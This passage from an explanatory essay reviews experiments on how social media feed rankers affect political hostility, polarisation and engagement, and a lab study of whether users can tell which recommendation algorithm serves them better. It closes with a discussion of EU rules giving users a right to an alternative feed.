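All of these are points on scales from 0 to 100, and all are statistically significant. The effects on anger and sadness were gone by the survey the day after the study. For participants' ratings of the other party in that survey, chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one in either experiment about once in 28 experiments. That is modest evidence from each experiment alone, but the two experiments moved people's feelings in opposite directions, as the researchers had predicted. Three-quarters of participants said they had not noticed the extension affecting their experience of X, so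 few were likely to be giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

The size of the effects is harder to interpret because feelings changed by about the same amount in both experiments, although the first cut exposure to hostile posts by 91 percent and the second raised it by only 23 percent. If each post had the same influence, the first effect should have been about four times as large. The margins of error are wide enough that the effects could really differ, or the inserted posts from users' own side may be unusually provocative.

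Because the extension kept X's other posts in place, this experiment tests one feature of a feed much more precisely than a switch to a chronological feed does. It shows that the hostile posts changed people's feelings, but not that X's ranker promoted those posts. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. This suggests that a ranker that rewards engagement would show people more political posts, including more hostile ones, but not that it would rank hostile political posts above moderate ones.

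Reports differ on whether showing people fewer hostile posts reduces engagement. In the 2024 version, Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on visits, time spent, likes or reposts. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that people with less hostile feeds spent somewhat less time on X and gave fewer likes. In the 2024 figures, people with fewer hostile posts also liked a smaller share of the posts they saw (4.2 percent, compared with 5.0 percent in the comparison group) and reposted a smaller share (0.46 percent, compared with 0.74 percent). A small loss of engagement therefore seems more likely than none.

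The choice of the eight attitudes is open to dispute. Opposing cooperation with the other party is a legitimate position, and a person may be angry at a party because of something it did. A post had to express four of the attitudes to count as hostile, which excludes most ordinary criticism. Even so, a third of the political posts that participants saw counted as hostile, so the rule covered much more than rare extremes. The effects were similar for Democrats and Republicans, which addresses the concern that the rule would calm only one side. People could still object that researchers, or a company, would be deciding which political anger people see.

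### Five rankers on three platforms

A one-week study of people using X on a computer gives little evidence of what would happen over months or on other platforms. For *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) held a competition for new ranking algorithms, chose three of the entries and added two of their own. From September 2024 to February 2025, an extension applied one of the five algorithms to the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of each participant in the treatment groups. The sample had 9,386 people, including 2,729 whose feeds were left unchanged.

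| Ranker | What it did | Effect on polarisation index (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Fall, not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, attacks and outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives took unexpected positions | Fall, not significant |
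| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties' supporters to value | Fall, not significant |
| Add News | Inserted news on topics of interest to the user, from 95 credible outlets of varied politics | −0.044 |

Across all five, the index of affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations, which would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 49th. On the thermometer, the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other party shrank by 1.5 points. The researchers estimate that the gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year in the United States over four decades, so the change would reverse two and a half years of growth. But some of the reduction came from people feeling cooler towards their own party, which not everybody would count as an improvement.

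The result is barely significant, and it is one of ten main outcomes the researchers registered in advance. If none of the rankers had any effect and the ten outcomes were independent, there would still be a 40 percent chance that at least one would pass the usual 5 percent test. The result agrees with that of Piccardi and colleagues, which makes a real effect more likely. All five rankers also moved the index in the same direction, but this is weaker evidence than five independent comparisons would be, because the researchers compared them all with the same control group.

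Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being, empathy for the other side or support for political violence. They also found no effect on knowledge of the news, even from the ranker that added news. General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100.

Active time fell by 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, but rose by 19 seconds on X. If X's ranking had already maximised the time people spent there, any change should have lowered it. The increase therefore suggests that the ranking had not done so, at least for people on computers. The paper's subtitle, which refers to reducing polarisation "without sacrificing engagement", fits the result on X better than those on Facebook and Reddit.

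Users also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations. The decline was largest with Add News (0.068) and Challenging Stereotypes (0.064). Both added posts from accounts that users didn't follow, and Stray and colleagues suggest that these may have displaced posts users valued. Add News had the largest effect on polarisation but also the worst effect on users' experience. The ranker that moved bridging posts up and toxic ones down did almost as well on polarisation with no significant harm to users' experience, which makes it the most promising of the five.

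This conflict can't arise in the same way with Jahanbakhsh and colleagues' sliders, because the user sets the goal. But users are unlikely to move a slider to become slightly fairer to their opponents. If less hostility mainly benefits everyone else, somebody other than the individual user has to decide how much a ranker should reduce her enjoyment to achieve it.

Six months is long for such a study, but many people dropped out. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, only 3,739 answered the last survey. The researchers found no sign that dropout rates differed between groups, which makes the comparison between groups more reliable, but the people who stayed may not be typical. Three of the rankers also started late because of technical delays.

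Stray and colleagues argue that the effects would be larger if a platform adopted such a ranker for everyone. The ranker would then also reach people's phones, where most social media use takes place, and journalists and politicians would have a reason to write calmer posts. This is plausible, because publishers and parties complained that Facebook's 2018 change pressured them in the opposite direction. But creators would also learn to imitate whatever the new classifiers score highly, for example by writing posts that sound curious and compassionate but are neither. A test on scattered volunteers gives nobody a reason to do this, so it would not reveal the problem.

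### Choosing between two algorithms

A regulator could avoid deciding which goal is best by requiring platforms to offer several rankers and let people choose. This helps only if people can tell which ranker serves them better. Schleef (2026), in *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, tested whether they can in an online experiment with 284 Americans, using lotteries in place of posts or products. Each lottery could pay $10, $5 or nothing, and participants could see the chances. Schleef could therefore know how good each option was for each person, which nobody knows about posts.

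Schleef first measured how much each person disliked risk. Participants then chose from lists of ten lotteries, ten times with each of two algorithms. One sorted the lotteries by their value to that person. The other, the "platform" algorithm, subtracted what a lottery would cost the platform:

score = value to the user − expected payout

with both terms scaled to run from 0 to 1. Suppose a cautious person thinks that $5 for certain is as good as a lottery with a 40 percent chance of $10, a 40 percent chance of $5 and a 20 percent chance of nothing. The lottery pays $6 on average. The first algorithm treats the two options as equal, but the platform algorithm puts the certain $5 higher because it costs a dollar less. It gives people the level of risk they like and keeps some of the money.

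People chose lotteries worth $0.70 less on average with the platform algorithm than with the better one. They had some sense of the ranking's quality, because they took the top item only 21 percent of the time with the platform algorithm, compared with 45 percent with the better one. But they spent about 18 seconds on each choice with either algorithm, so they didn't use the better list to save time.

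They then received $1 each, which they could use to influence which of two algorithms, known to them only as "1" and "2", would order their last ten lists. Leaving a slider in the middle was free and gave each algorithm a 50 percent chance. Each extra percentage point for one algorithm cost 2 cents, so guaranteeing it cost the whole dollar. On average, people paid 14 cents towards the better algorithm.

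In an earlier version of the paper, Schleef estimated that people who gained an extra dollar from the better algorithm paid only about 15 cents more for it, and concluded that people seem to underestimate its benefit. He dropped this claim in the July 2026 version. Spending the full dollar raises the chance of getting the better algorithm from 50 to 100 percent, so it buys only half of that algorithm's advantage. Only one of the last ten choices could count towards a participant's pay, so an average advantage of $0.70 made spending the dollar worth about 35 cents. Spending it would pay off only if the advantage were more than $2, and it was not that large at any level of risk aversion. Anyone who wanted to earn the most should therefore have left the slider in the middle, and by that standard people paid too much for the better algorithm.

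People's payments had almost nothing to do with how much they personally gained. Their gains, the time they saved and the order in which they saw the algorithms together explained about 3 percent of the differences in what they paid. In the earlier version, with a sample of 298, Schleef reports that 88 people paid to get the worse algorithm. Measurement error could explain part of the weak relationship, because ten choices with each algorithm give only a rough estimate of what a person gains from it. Even so, many people evidently couldn't tell which algorithm was better for them after trying both.

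Schleef argues that real platforms would be harder to judge, since products and prices differ in many more ways than these lotteries do. But the experiment lasted only twenty rounds, while people use real feeds for years and may learn from friends or reviewers which feed is better. Participants also got no description of either algorithm, and a label such as "ranks by what is best for you, minus what it costs us" might have changed the result considerably.

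### Legal rights to another feed

The European Union already gives people this kind of choice. Under Article 38 of its Digital Services Act, the largest platforms must offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling, the automated use of personal data to assess things such as someone's interests or behaviour. Since August 2023, this duty has applied to the first companies the EU designated. Australia's 2026 proposal for an opt-out would also depend on users to make the choice.

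Article 38 guarantees users an alternative but doesn't require it to be good. A platform can comply by offering a chronological feed, which may show people who opt out less uncivil content but more posts from untrustworthy sources, as Guess and colleagues found when they tested one on Facebook.

Many people won't use the right. X already had a chronological tab when Gauthier and colleagues recruited their participants, yet three-quarters of the participants were using the algorithmic default. Some must have preferred it. But if people are as poor at judging rankers as they were in Schleef's experiment, a regulator can't treat their use of the default as proof that it serves them well.

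A stronger version of the right would let other companies supply the ranker. Schleef recounts that in 1997 Resnick and Varian imagined online shops and recommenders as separate businesses that customers could combine as they liked. In 2020, Francis Fukuyama and colleagues proposed something similar for large platforms, called "middleware". The social network Bluesky already lets people subscribe to different feeds. Users would still have to choose, but they could rely on a provider's reputation or on published tests instead of comparing two unlabelled lists.

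Sliders like those Jahanbakhsh and colleagues built could be one of the options. They might meet the EU's condition, because the user enters her own weights and the platform doesn't have to infer anything about her. But in the studies, the sliders reordered posts from X's "For you" feed, which X had selected using its predictions about that user. To offer sliders without profiling, a platform would also have to select posts another way, for example by taking them only from accounts the user follows.
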